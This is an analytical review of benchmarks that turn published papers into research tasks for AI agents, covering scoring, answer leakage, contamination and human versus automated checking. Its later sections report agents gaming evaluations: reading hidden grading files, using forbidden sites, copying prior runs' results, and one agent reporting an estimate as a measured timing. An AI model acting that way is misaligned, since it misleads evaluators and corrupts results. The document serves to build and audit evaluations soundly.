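Language models process text in fragments called tokens. Building a Scientist World task took a median of 28 million input tokens and 0.4 GPU-hours. The averages are higher, at 51 million tokens and 2.3 GPU-hours, because some papers needed far more. The median for RSI-Forge was 170 million tokens, and the author agent typically used about 82% of a task's total. Wang and colleagues give no figure for GPU time. Almost all the input tokens repeated text that the model had recently processed, which providers usually charge less for.

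In *NatureBench*, an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 to solve a task used 24 million input tokens on average and cost about $22. At that rate, building a task would cost roughly $25 for Scientist World and $150 for RSI-Forge, though the models and their prices differ. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of the several weeks of work behind each PaperBench rubric.

### The reported score or a rebuilt one

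The paper's reported score is a simple target to use, and the paper's readers would recognise it. But the original work may have used much more computing power than the agent has. One *NatureBench* task comes from the paper on the Nucleotide Transformer, a model trained on a large body of DNA and then adapted to many prediction problems. An agent running on GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions for this task. It trained smaller models from scratch and finished 14% below the published scores on average. It had four hours and one GPU, which was probably far too little to repeat the original training.

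The builders' own checks suggest that this problem affects many tasks. The two agents that had tried to reproduce the papers' methods did better when they could choose their own. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published score or beat it on 41 tasks, up from 30, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 29, up from 21. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to produce a result on only one task, compared with 29 when it had to follow the papers. The builders attribute the difference mainly to the heavier training and more complicated software that the papers' methods required. So for some tasks, the paper's own method may not be able to reach the published score under the agent's conditions.

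A reproduced baseline avoids this mismatch because the paper's method and the agent's method run on the same data under the same rules. But someone has to rebuild the paper's method well. If the builder makes a mistake, or shrinks the experiment until the method loses its advantage, the baseline is too easy to beat. Scientist World's loose automatic check could pass such a baseline, and its comparison with the paper's older methods might miss one that is only a few points too weak.

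RSI-Forge's results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. On a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is the target, the median baseline score was 0.46 in tasks where at least one model beat the baseline and 0.76 in tasks where none did. A low baseline could be a poor reproduction, or an accurate reproduction of a method that left plenty of room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 built the baselines and later beat 63 of them. Those wins are partly a comparison between two attempts by the same model, one limited to the paper's method and the other free to try anything.

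When a builder has the resources, the ResearchGym approach is better than using either bar alone. If the rebuilt method reaches the reported score, the two bars match. If it doesn't, the builder can use the rebuilt score and publish the difference, so that readers know what an agent has beaten.

### Three ways to score an improvement

Raw scores from different tasks can't be averaged, because one task may measure accuracy and another an error in metres. *NatureBench* expresses each result as a fraction of the published score:

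*g* = *d* × (*m* − *s*) / |*s*|.

Here *m* is the agent's score, *s* is the published score, and *d* is 1 if higher is better or −1 if lower is better. A result counts as matching the paper if *g* is at least 0, and as surpassing it if *g* is above 0.1.

The division causes trouble when the published score is close to zero. If the paper reports an error of 0.10 and the agent also gets 0.10, *g* is 0. But if the paper reports 0.02 and the agent gets 0.10, then

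*g* = −1 × (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.02 = −4.

If these errors are shares of wrong answers, the same results expressed as accuracy are 0.98 and 0.90, and *g* is only −0.08. An instance with no valid submission gets −1, so a working program can score worse than no program. The twelve agents' average *g* scores ranged from −2.0 to −11.8, although their median scores were between −0.01 and −0.40. The builders therefore rank agents by how many tasks they surpass.

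That measure also has a problem when the published score is high. If a metric can't exceed 1, the highest possible value of *g* is (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is above the 0.1 needed to surpass the published result only if *s* is below about 0.909. An agent can't surpass a published accuracy of 0.95 even with perfect predictions. One task, on predicting the products of chemical reactions, has a published accuracy of 0.908, so an agent would need an accuracy above 0.9988 to surpass it.

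The 0.1 line is demanding even where an agent can reach it. The invented paper's 83.0% is a relative improvement of only 2.2% over the old loss's 81.2%. Of the five papers in ResearchGym, all of which won conference distinctions, only one improved on its strongest older method by more than 10% on the main measures.

Wang and colleagues measure progress from a starting solution towards a target:

*b* = (*v* − *w*) / (*u* − *w*).

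Here *v* is the agent's score, *w* is the starting solution's and *u* is the target. One of their tasks is to estimate the state of the weather from noisy observations of half its components. The starting solution has an error of 1.786, the reproduced method has 1.390 and the target is 1.156. The reproduced method therefore scores

(1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786) = 0.629.

The formula works for errors as well as accuracies, because the signs cancel. It also avoids dividing by a tiny published score. But the result depends on the target, which the author agent chooses. The target may be a theoretical limit or the score of a solution that uses information the solving agent won't have. With a target of 1.000, the same method would score 0.504. The choice of target doesn't affect whether an agent beats the reproduced method, so how often agents beat it is easier to interpret than the average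 score.

Lu and colleagues compare each gain with the gains of a fixed group of models. They call the result Frontier-Normalized Improvement:

FNI = 100 × Σ *w* × *δ* / (*σ* × *b*).

The sum runs over all the metrics in a task. For each metric, *δ* is the agent's gain over the reproduced method, *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's gains, and *w* is the metric's weight. The last quantity, *b*, is the average size of the group's scores on the task before this final division, ignoring plus and minus signs. (It isn't the *b* in Wang and colleagues' formula.)

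Suppose a task has one metric and three models in the group, which gain 1, 2 and 3 points of accuracy. The standard deviation is 1 and the average size is 2, so the models score 50, 100 and 150. A later model that gained 4 points would score

100 × 4 / (1 × 2) = 200.

Dividing by *σ* puts a gain in accuracy and a reduction in calculations on a common scale, which matters when a task has several metrics. Lu and colleagues keep the group fixed so that adding a new model doesn't change the older scores.

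A positive FNI means that the agent beat the reproduced method, but only the original metric shows whether the improvement is large enough to matter. If the three models had gained 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 points, they would still have scored 50, 100 and 150. An FNI of 100 therefore doesn't mean that a method is twice as good as the paper's.

### Why the success rates differ so much

The best agent surpassed the published result on 17.8% of *NatureBench* tasks. Models beat the baseline on 57% of the tasks tested in RSI-Forge, and 74% of attempts beat the baseline in Scientist World, but the three sets of results came from very different conditions.

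| Condition | *NatureBench* | Wang and colleagues (RSI-Forge) | Lu and colleagues (Scientist World) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used | All 90 | 120 of 210, chosen at random from the main run | 10 of 1,000, chosen from those needing less computing |
| Bar | Reported score | Reproduced baseline | Reproduced baseline |
| Margin required | More than 10% | Any | Any |
| Agent starts with | Data and a task description | A working solution | Data, rules and evaluation code, but no method |
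| Budget | 4 hours and at most one GPU | Three sessions of up to 60 minutes | Up to 30 GPU-hours |
| What counts as a success | The best of 12 agents surpasses a task | Any of four models beats the baseline in any session | One attempt by one model beats the baseline |
| Result | 17.8% of tasks | 68 of 120 tasks (57%) | 74% of attempts |

Much of the gap between the first two results comes from different rules for counting a success. If matching the published score is enough, the best NatureBench agent, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeds on 47.8% of the tasks. In RSI-Forge, the best single model, GPT-5.6-sol, beat the baseline on 65 tasks, or 54%. The remaining gap is small, but the RSI-Forge model is newer and the tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the two standards are equally hard to meet.

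Scientist World's higher rate more likely comes from its choice of tasks, not from the counting rules, since the rate is an average over 16 models, including the weaker ones. The tasks are small, and agents could use up to 30 GPU-hours on each, while the builders typically needed less than one to build a task. That allowance gave every agent room to test many variants, although the GPU-hours an attempt used explained almost none of the variation in scores.

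The sample is also small. Running sixteen models on ten tasks gives about 160 attempts, but only ten different baselines to beat. One baseline that was far too weak could raise the success rate by several points. When the agents could start from the reproduced method, their success rate was 84%.

The 74% reported by Lu and colleagues shows that the agents usually beat another agent's reconstruction of the researchers' method, in an experiment small enough to repeat cheaply. Lu and colleagues describe this as AI surpassing human researchers, which overstates the result. Wang and colleagues are more careful and state that beating one of their baselines does not establish an advance on the original research problem.

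The NatureBench results probably understate what the agents could do with more time. NatureBench examined 900 attempts by ten of the agents and attributed 24% of the failures mainly to a lack of time or computing, and 45% to a poor choice of method, which a larger budget might not fix. But the agents could submit solutions repeatedly and see their scores against the published result, an advantage that agents in the other two projects didn't have.

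In NatureBench, 46% of the agents' successful attempts turned a scientific problem into a standard prediction task, and another 18% relied mainly on tuning. In one of the better results, Claude Opus 4.7 had to identify cancer genes from networks of interacting genes, and it combined several neural networks designed for such data. It scored 17.7% above the published results on average, using a known type of neural network rather than a new method.

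In RSI-Forge, a model read the logs and labeled 95% of the winning sessions as involving more than parameter tuning. That category includes repairing a program that would not run, and no human checked the labels. Some changes were substantial. In one task, the reproduced method used a single estimate of an uncertain quantity, and the agent's version averaged over its possible values.

The agents were less careful about judging whether a change had helped. In the sessions with usable records, 44% of the improvements that Claude Opus 5 accepted were smaller than the standard error of the new score, as were 73% of those that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted. Some agents also submitted a worse solution than one they had saved earlier. These habits matter when a task requires no minimum margin, because a tiny difference on the test set is then enough to win.

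### Training a model on the results

Lu and colleagues used records from Scientist World to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It was too weak to carry out a research project, so they trained it only to propose ideas. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 examples, each pairing a task with the reasoning and final idea from an earlier attempt.

The model was then trained on 1,500 ideas that agents had already tested. Training compared each idea with others for the same task, making the model more likely to propose those that had scored well and less likely to propose the rest. The rewards came only from measured results, with no model judge. For about half the examples, the reward used only the hidden test score. For the others, it also included a penalty for doing better on the visible test than on the hidden one.

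To test the training, Lu and colleagues used ten papers that were not in the model's training data. Each version of the model proposed one idea per paper, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out all 30 ideas under the same conditions.

| FNI over ten papers | Before training | After imitation | After learning from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 41.2 | 83.9 | 106.3 |
| Mean | 51.5 | 62.8 | 89.9 |

Lu and colleagues report a 158% gain in the median score, while the mean rose by 75%. With one idea per paper, a few lucky runs could account for much of either gain, and the scores also became more spread out after training. The experiment is a promising first test, but a reliable estimate would need several ideas per paper.

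The small, untrained model's ideas had a median score of 41, so in at least half of the tasks they were enough to beat the paper's rebuilt method. Either much of the improvement came from GPT-5.6 Sol implementing the ideas well, or some of the rebuilt methods were easy to beat. The 30 runs don't include GPT-5.6 Sol working from its own ideas, a comparison that would help to separate the two explanations.

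A weak baseline does less harm in this kind of training than in an evaluation, because the training compares ideas for the same task, and subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the differences between them. A faulty metric is more dangerous because it can change which idea appears to be best.

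## Keeping the answer away from the agent

An agent can match a reference number or beat a baseline by finding the paper's answer instead of working it out, because the solution is already published. For the invented loss-function paper, the repository contains the new loss and the abstract gives the 83.0%. Copies of both may be on several websites, and a language model may have learned from them in training. Builders can remove files and restrict web access, but they can't remove the answer from a model that was trained on it.

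### In the repository

NatureGym, the pipeline behind *NatureBench*, sorts files with one question: does the task need this file whatever method the agent uses? The agent should start exactly where the paper's method starts, so it gets the inputs to the method but none of the method's own steps or outputs. For an improvement task based on the invented paper, the rule would work like this:

| Material | Decision | Reason |
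|---|---|---|
| Training images and their labels | Keep | Every method learns from them |
| Test images | Keep | Every method has to classify them |
| Test labels | Move to the grader | Only the scoring program needs them |
| Resized copies of the images | Keep | All the compared methods use them |
| Difficulty ratings for the images | Remove | Only the new loss uses them |
| Code for the new loss | Remove | It is the method |
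| Trained classifier, saved predictions and logs | Remove | The method produced them |
| Code for the old loss | Remove | An agent can attempt the task without it |
| README | Rewrite | It explains the data but also names the paper and its result |

The difficulty ratings could be in an ordinary column of the file that lists the images, where a quick search for the method's name would miss them. An agent that noticed the ratings might guess that the new loss gives hard images more weight. NatureGym's agents therefore read the paper, code and data together before deciding what to keep. A separate review repeats the check, and a repair step removes leaks and restores missing files. The finished task must also not reveal which paper it came from.

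The rule suits tasks that allow any method. In a reproduction task, the agent needs the new loss, and the builder hides only the results. Garikaparthi and colleagues allow any method but still supply the code for older ones. This code gives the agent a working start, but it may also narrow the agent's ideas. The researchers found that agents settled on one approach early, often influenced by that code.

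For each EXP-Bench task, Kon and colleagues list the files to hide from the agent, such as the README and the scripts that contain the solution. A program removes these files from each agent's fresh copy of the repository, including any repositories nested inside it. The agent is not allowed to switch to older versions of the code, since the repository's history can still contain the deleted files.

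Masking too much can make a task unsolvable. Suppose the file with the new loss also contains the only code that can decode the image labels. If the builder deletes the whole file, no agent can train a classifier. The *NatureBench* builders dropped 45 tasks after trial runs with the original papers, for reasons that included missing information and leaked answers.

Garikaparthi and colleagues' checks cover both errors. People confirm that the starter code runs and that no hint of the method remains. The builders also put the method back to confirm the target scores. This is a good test for excessive masking too, because the method would probably fail if something essential were missing.

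Builders can also leak the answer in materials they write themselves, which a file-by-file mask of the authors' repository would not catch. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a run that evaluators judged invalid because the task description contained the answer and the agent submitted it without training a model. An expert who reviewed one of Wang and colleagues' RSI-Forge tasks found that the supplied files revealed how the builders had constructed the hidden test cases.

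### On the web

Starace and colleagues let PaperBench agents browse the web but forbade certain sites for each paper, including the authors' repository and any other replication online. The human participants had to follow the same rule. After each run, a program searched the agent's logs for forbidden addresses, and a person reviewed the matches. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of the 646 runs (1.5%) had used forbidden material and gave each a score of zero. The true number may be higher, because the program would miss a copy of the code at an unlisted address.

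*NatureBench* disables web search for every agent so that none can look up the paper or its dataset. Wang and colleagues go further and let the agent's container connect only to the language model.

Both approaches are unrealistic in some way. PaperBench agents can read software documentation and study earlier papers, as a researcher would, but they have to ignore the authors' code, which a researcher would normally look at first. A search ban is easier to enforce, but the agent has to work without the field's literature. Some of the NatureBench agents that failed because they chose a poor method might have chosen a better one after reading earlier papers. The benchmark's published scores all come from runs without search, so readers can't tell from them how much the ban lowered performance.

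As a compromise, Garikaparthi and colleagues let their agents search the web and the scientific literature but restricted the web search. They gave it a cutoff of October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers, including conference pages, project sites and copies of the preprints. The cutoff alone might not have been enough, because two of the five papers appeared as preprints on 21 and 23 October 2024.

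This arrangement seems best for recent papers, provided that someone also checks the logs. It leaves the agent most of the literature that existed when the authors did their work. An older paper would need an earlier cutoff, and the agent would lose years of unrelated documentation and research.

### In the training data

Masking files and blocking sites does not remove what a model learned in training. Grading can limit some uses of that knowledge. Rerunning the agent's code, as PaperBench does, exposes a result, such as 83.0%, that the agent remembered rather than obtained from an experiment. But if the agent remembers the paper's loss function, it can use it to write working code, and the grader will have no reason to reject that code.

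The usual defence is to choose papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Garikaparthi and colleagues mainly tested GPT-5, which has a cutoff of 30 September 2024. They chose conferences that published their proceedings after January 2025, then checked when each paper had first appeared as a preprint. The preprint date matters more because a model can learn from a preprint months before the conference. Two of the papers had first appeared in October, only about three weeks after the cutoff.

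This protection doesn't extend to newer models. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose their five papers based on the leading models of August 2025, but they also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which came out later that year. All five papers were public by June 2025, so the original date check can't rule out that these two models were trained on them. The older papers in *NatureBench*, some from 2022, have even less protection.

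Starace and colleagues foresaw the same problem with PaperBench, because the original code for almost all of its papers is online. They thought the models of early 2025 were probably unaffected because the papers were so recent, but warned that later models might have learned the code in training and get inflated scores. The released code is often incomplete, though, so even a model that had memorized all of it would not earn full marks. Starace and colleagues also keep some further tasks private, but this protects only the task materials, since the papers themselves are public.

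Replacing old tasks with new ones is a more lasting solution, and automated pipelines have made it practical. However, a higher score on the new set may mean only that its tasks are easier. To check this, an evaluator can run a model whose training cutoff precedes both sets of papers. If that model also does better on the new set, the tasks have probably become easier.

There is little direct evidence of how much prior exposure raises scores. A clean experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the paper, then give both the same task. None of these benchmarks does this. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that models were worse at detecting paper-code discrepancies in papers from outside their training data, but those papers may also differ in other ways.

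Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested the agent after telling it each withheld method's main idea, without code or settings. The results give a rough sense of how much remembering a method might help. The table shows the agent's scores as a fraction of the paper's, with 0 for a run that produced no valid result.

| Task | Average of three runs without the hint | One run with the hint |
|---|---|---|
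| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Processing text about materials | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The hint seems to help on three tasks, but the scores vary so much between runs that luck could explain much of the difference. The hinted run beat the best run without a hint only on the materials task. In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea and planned to implement it faithfully, but its program never generated the training data the method depends on.

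Results from *NatureBench* also suggest that knowing the method isn't enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worse when it was given the paper and had to follow its method. However, remembering tested code could help much more than reading a short hint. Newer agents are better at carrying out ideas, so they may gain more from remembering one.

### How often agents took shortcuts

Preventive measures sometimes fail, so builders also inspect what agents did. After each *NatureBench* run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks for signs that the agent fabricated its output, recovered the answers or exploited the grader's feedback. A flagged run gets no score and counts as a failure.

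NatureBench reports 13 voided runs for GPT-5.5 and none for the two Claude Opus models. For the other models, readers can calculate the number from the difference between the share of runs with any score and the share with a valid one.

| Model | Voided runs out of 90 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 |
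| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M3 | 0 each |

That makes 34 of 1,080 runs, or 3.1%, and 13 of them were GPT-5.5's. Even with those runs voided, GPT-5.5 matched the published score on 44.4% of tasks, second to Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.8%. Without the judge, GPT-5.5 could have ranked first.

The judge is a Claude model, so it may have been lenient towards the Claude agents, but it also passed every scored run by three models from other developers. NatureBench reviewed the tasks most open to abuse and found that agents that submitted many times were nearly always making legitimate improvements.

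The log monitor that Kon and colleagues use for EXP-Bench flags placeholder data as well as attempts to look up the answer. When it finds a violation, it also searches the log for a possible cause, such as a program error. This is useful because an agent that uses placeholder data after a failed download may not have seen the answer.

Kon and colleagues discard flagged attempts before running any code, but their main results don't show how many they flagged. They also skipped some attempts to save time, so the number of attempts whose code they didn't run isn't a count of violations.

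Wang and colleagues used a language model to search the records from RSI-Forge and found that agents had accessed hidden grading material, or another run's graded record, in 22 of the 480 three-session series (4.6%). The restrictions on the test data had gaps, and some tasks left other grading material accessible. No human checked the model's labels, and the search could find only access that appeared in the records.

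Wang and colleagues kept these 22 series in their main results. Excluding them changed no model's median score by more than 0.006 on the scale from starting solution to target, and the ranking stayed the same. Of the 68 tasks on which a model beat the reproduced baseline, four included a successful session with flagged access. Even if all four successes depended on that access, models would still have beaten the baseline on 64 of 120 tasks, or 53% instead of 57%.

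The rates from the three benchmarks, 1.5%, 3.1% and 4.6%, don't show which one is most secure. Starace and colleagues counted only the use of forbidden websites, while NatureBench's judge checked for several kinds of shortcut. Wang and colleagues counted three sessions as one series, so each series had more chances to contain a violation. A low rate can also mean that the checker missed violations.

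Builders can test the checker by planting violations. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested theirs this way. It is an agent that inspects logs, code changes and edited files after each run, and they refined its instructions based on the violations it missed. In early trials, they also found that one agent had copied results left on the machine by previous runs. They isolated the workspaces before the final runs, because an earlier attempt can leak an answer even when the repository and the web are secure.

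## How much human checking remains

Agents now build most paper-derived tasks, and other agents check them. People still take part in nearly every project, but their roles and the stage at which they step in vary. EXP-Bench reports that reviewers with the original code and results mostly needed to do light consistency checks. Later projects suggest that such checks, which would let a few people oversee thousands of tasks, are not enough everywhere, because many serious faults appear only when someone runs a task and studies what happened.

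### What people do in each project

| Project | What people do | When | Published human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues (PaperBench) | Write every rubric and review it with one of the paper's authors | Before release | Several weeks per rubric |
| Kon and colleagues (EXP-Bench) | Compare finished tasks with the paper and code | At the end of the pipeline | Mostly light checks |
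| *NatureBench* | Confirm critical corrections, take over failed repairs and decide which tasks to drop | During and after construction | No hours given |
| Wang, Meng and colleagues (ReproBridge) | Reproduce every reference result, then check a sample of the agents' results | Before and after the agents' attempts | No hours given |
| Wang and colleagues (RSI-Forge) | Rate 90 of the 210 tasks | After acceptance | No hours given |
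| Lu and colleagues (Scientist World) | Design the pipeline, but review no papers or tasks | Before construction | Not applicable |

Builders report machine costs in detail but rarely say how many hours people worked. Apart from the weeks spent on each PaperBench rubric, the clearest figure is from SciReplicate-Bench, for which Xiang and colleagues spent 12 hours per paper preparing repositories. Without such figures from the newer projects, nobody can tell whether automation has reduced total human work or moved it from writing tasks to repairing them.

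The timing of human work matters as much as the amount. In NatureGym, the pipeline behind *NatureBench*, people step in when a model overturns an important decision, makes extensive corrections, is unsure or can't complete a repair. This saves time, but the process doesn't send people faults that no model detects. The experts who rated RSI-Forge tasks could notice such faults, but their ratings didn't affect which tasks were accepted.

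### From 160 tasks to 90

About 160 *NatureBench* tasks passed all 36 automated checks. Before releasing them, the builders had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each one as an ordinary test-taker, then examined its score and the record of its actions alongside the task's files. An agent trying to get a high score explores a task in ways that a scripted baseline doesn't, so it can run into a fault nobody thought to check for.

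This first round exposed six kinds of fault:

- The input gave away the answer. For the invented loss-function paper, this would happen if the name of each test image included its class.
- The task was distorted, so that a simple formula gave the exact answer and there was nothing to learn.
- The metric gave a shortcut as much credit as a real solution.
- The grader disagreed with the instructions or with the stored reference score.
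- The software or the computing environment failed.
- Some of the data was missing.

The builders repaired small faults that they could verify and dropped tasks that they couldn't fix. They kept tasks on which the agent merely scored badly, ran out of time or broke the rules, because dropping those would have skewed the benchmark towards tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do.

For the second round, the builders gave Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the original papers and told them to follow the published methods. The builders split each method into components, such as preprocessing, training and the loss function, and rated the agent's version of each component as full, partial or missing. If the score was unexpected, they decided whether the agent, the computing budget or the task was responsible.

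They also inspected every task regardless of its score. For example, they checked whether the published score came from the same dataset the grader used, and whether it was on the same scale as the grader's score. An accuracy stored as 83.0 in one file and 0.830 in another would fail the second check. After people reviewed the findings, the builders dropped 45 tasks and made minor repairs to 17.

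About 70 tasks were removed in all, so the first round must have removed about 25 and left about 135 for the second. Of those 135, 62 (46%) needed repair or removal, although every one had passed the automated checks. A light comparison with the paper would probably have caught a mismatched scale, but it would have been less likely to reveal that the data didn't support the paper's method or that an agent could recover the answers from the input.

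The result doesn't directly contradict Kon and colleagues, whose EXP-Bench tasks reuse the original authors' scripts. The NatureBench builders had to write a new grader and split the data again for each task, which created more chances for error. But EXP-Bench's published HEAL and speech-recognition tasks also have flaws that remained after its review.

The trial runs were probably cheap compared with expert labour. Claude Opus 4.7's later attempts at the finished tasks cost about $22 each, so one run of all 160 would cost about $3,500. The human time spent interpreting the runs may well have cost more.

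### What 30 reproductions out of 90 mean

Claude Opus 4.6, following the papers' methods, succeeded on 30 of the final 90 tasks, where success meant scoring no more than 5% below the published score. It scored between 5% and 20% below on another 16, and did worse or produced no result on the remaining 44.

A successful reproduction is strong evidence that a task is sound, because the data, the grader and the published score must fit together well enough for the method to work. A failure is harder to interpret, since the agent may have simplified the method, the budget may have been too small, or the task may lack something the method needs. *NatureBench* attributes most of the failures to the first two causes, but these are hard to separate from the third when an agent simplifies a method because it can't find a file.

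Neither auditing agent succeeded on 55 of the tasks, so confidence in those tasks depends mainly on inspection. The builders point out that on the 16 tasks where both agents succeeded, the scores were very close to the published ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because runs that fell far short of the published scores didn't count as successes.

None of this makes the 55 tasks faulty. A valid result from a different method can also show that the published score is achievable, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 41 tasks when it chose its own method. A builder could label each task as reproduced, reached by another method, or only inspected, and report agents' results separately for each group. If an agent does much worse on the tasks that were only inspected, they may be harder, or some may be broken. Rerunning the paper's method on a sample of them with a larger compute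 budget would help show which.

### What needed repair in RSI-Forge

Wang and colleagues started 213 tasks for RSI-Forge's main set. They lost 14 at the design stage, 1 during building, 9 when an independent agent tried to reproduce the paper's method, and 9 in the final test.

Of the 180 accepted tasks, 79% needed repairs before they were accepted. The design needed repair in 53% of the 180, the build in 45%, the reproduction in 21% and the final test in 20%. Tasks that needed repair needed it at 1.8 of these stages on average.

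A model read the records of these repairs and classified the faults. One repair could involve several.

| Fault | Share of repairs | How it could affect the invented paper's task |
|---|---|---|
| A check could not detect the failure it was meant to catch | 66% | A test for the new loss also passes the old one |
| The instructions were wrong or incomplete | 63% | They don't explain how to average the loss over a batch |
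| A check inspected a different copy of the code | 54% | The check reads the starting solution while the grader runs the agent's version |
| A solution could gain points without doing the intended work | 37% | A program returns stored labels instead of classifying images |

Two of the three most common faults were in the checks, so a task can pass every check and still be broken. This may also explain some of the losses in NatureBench. The percentages in the table are rough because a model assigned the categories, and they cover only faults that the agents found.

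### Where experts and model judges disagree

After the tasks were built, Wang and colleagues had domain experts rate 90 of those in the main set, with one expert per task. Each expert had a doctorate in the relevant field, had not helped build the tasks and explained every rating in writing. Three model judges, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated the same tasks. Both groups scored each task on nine qualities from 1 to 5.

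| Quality | Experts | Model judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea does not exhaust the task | 3.09 | 3.98 | +0.89 |
| The task resists shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 | +0.58 |
| The task is faithful to the paper | 3.72 | 4.22 | +0.50 |
| The test set differs meaningfully from the development set | 4.33 | 4.67 | +0.34 |
| The task poses a real research problem | 4.39 | 4.59 | +0.20 |
| The metric measures the right thing | 4.40 | 4.49 | +0.09 |
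| The starting solution leaves room for improvement | 4.81 | 4.89 | +0.08 |
| The task has a single objective | 4.61 | 4.66 | +0.05 |
| The score separates better solutions from worse ones | 4.74 | 4.65 | −0.09 |
| Average | 4.24 | 4.54 | +0.30 |

The two groups nearly agree on qualities that a reader can assess from the instructions and the grader. They differ most on questions that require knowledge of the field or a sense of how someone might approach the problem. Gemini gave the highest scores, but excluding them only lowers the models' average to 4.39, and the two largest gaps remain.

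The low rating for whether one idea exhausts a task matters to anyone who plans to train agents on these tasks. A 3 means the first change to the starting solution is worthwhile but leaves more to gain, while a 1 means one change captures most of the possible improvement. One expert gave a 1 after a search method supplied with the task covered about 69% of the distance from the starting score to the target in roughly five minutes of processor time, so an agent could get a high score on that task without doing much research.

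The expert also cited results in which agents had reached the target in their first session. Only the experts saw summaries of agents' results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The model judges might have been stricter with the same information, but they could run code, so they could have tested how well the supplied search method worked.

Judging faithfulness requires a different kind of knowledge. One source paper used recordings of brain activity and a complex model that combined them with other data. The task kept the broad goal of recognising 50 classes without training examples, but replaced the recordings with small synthetic arrays and the model with a simple linear one. The expert rated its faithfulness 2, while the model judges gave it an average of 4.5. The task may still be a reasonable exercise, but a good score on it is little evidence of performance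 on the original problem.

Experts can also be wrong about a task. One suggested that an agent could cheat by repeatedly adjusting its answers based on its scores on the hidden test set, but the intended procedure never returns those scores to the agent. Expert comments therefore need checking against the running system, just as a model's comments do. Each task had only one expert, so it is unknown how often two experts would have agreed.

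The model judges also rated 34 tasks from RSI-Exam, a handmade benchmark. Over the eight qualities that applied to both sets, they gave RSI-Forge 4.58 and RSI-Exam 4.11. This is weak evidence that automated construction produces better tasks, because no experts rated the handmade set, one of the judges was the model that had built the RSI-Forge tasks, and the judges had been more lenient about shortcuts than the experts. Despite the lower overall score, the judges rated the handmade tasks as harder to exhaust with one idea, at 4.41 against 3.98.

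### Agents checking agents

Lu and colleagues rely entirely on automated checks for Scientist World. Each new agent starts one step below the level of progress the previous agent claimed and has to confirm that level from the code, logs and scores. These checks find many errors, and later agents sent work back 573 times.

| Check | Result in the 1,000 environments | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
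| The rebuilt method's score is close to the paper's | 99% within the margin | The wrong experiment producing a similar number |
| The rebuilt method beats the paper's baselines | 82% | Baselines that the agents built badly |
| Later agents audit earlier ones | 37% sent back at least once | An assumption that all the agents share |
| A separate agent approves the result | 100% | Anything that agent does not think to look for |

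The first two checks compare the environment with the published numbers and the order of the methods, which don't depend on the agents' opinions. The other two rely on agents noticing a problem. Even when different model families take turns, a plausible mistake can go unnoticed through several handovers because all the agents inherit the same files and work from similar instructions. For example, an early agent might choose an unusually easy set of images that preserves the paper's ranking of methods, and the task could then pass every later check despite being too easy.

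Approval was a condition of release, so the 100% approval rate can't show how many such mistakes remain. The NatureBench losses aren't a good estimate either, because Lu and colleagues' agents run the paper's method in every environment, which is close to the step that led the NatureBench builders to drop 45 tasks. But RSI-Forge has a similar step, and its experts still found problems afterwards.

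A random sample would give a direct estimate. Suppose people examined 60 of the 1,000 environments and found no serious faults. If 5% of all the environments were faulty, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be about

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046.

If human reviewers checked a random sample of 60 environments and found none faulty, the builders could be fairly confident that the true fault rate was below 5%. If the reviewers found six faulty environments, the rate would probably be between about 4% and 20%. Either result would be more informative than another round of approvals by agents, and reviewing 60 environments is a small job compared with building 1,000.

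### How well models detect invalid results

The best measurement of an automated auditor comes from ReproBridge, in which agents tried to reproduce published results. Wang, Meng and colleagues call an outcome invalid if the agent broke a rule about how it must obtain its number. An agent breaks the rules by copying a value instead of measuring it, replacing the required measurement with another, altering the inputs to the calculation, choosing which result to report after seeing the values, or computing the wrong statistic. A crash or an incorrect number doesn't count as invalid, and an invalid outcome doesn't mean the task is faulty.

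The audit begins with a program that searches for suspicious signs. A model called the Finder then inspects the code and logs to propose violations, and a second model, the Refuter, tries to overturn each one. A panel examines any case they can't settle, and cases that are still uncertain after that count as valid.

An auditor has to look beyond the final number. In one case, an agent timed part of a training pass at about 32.5 seconds, estimated the time for the full pass, and reported the estimate of 206 seconds as a measurement. It edited the result files several minutes after the program had finished. The 32.5 seconds would also have fallen within the accepted range, so the grader could not have detected the substitution by comparing numbers.

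To test the auditors, two people reviewed 818 outcomes from eight randomly chosen papers, including outcomes that no model had flagged. Each person recorded a judgement before seeing the other's, and they resolved disagreements by rechecking the evidence. They found 39 invalid outcomes. The main auditor, which ran on GPT-5.6-sol, missed 8 of them, and a second auditor, which ran on Claude Opus 5, missed 15. Each auditor wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes.

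The auditors also differed in how they treated particular models. The table covers results from the authors' unrepaired code that matched the reference numbers.

| Model that produced the results | Matching results | Flagged by GPT-5.6-sol | Flagged by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
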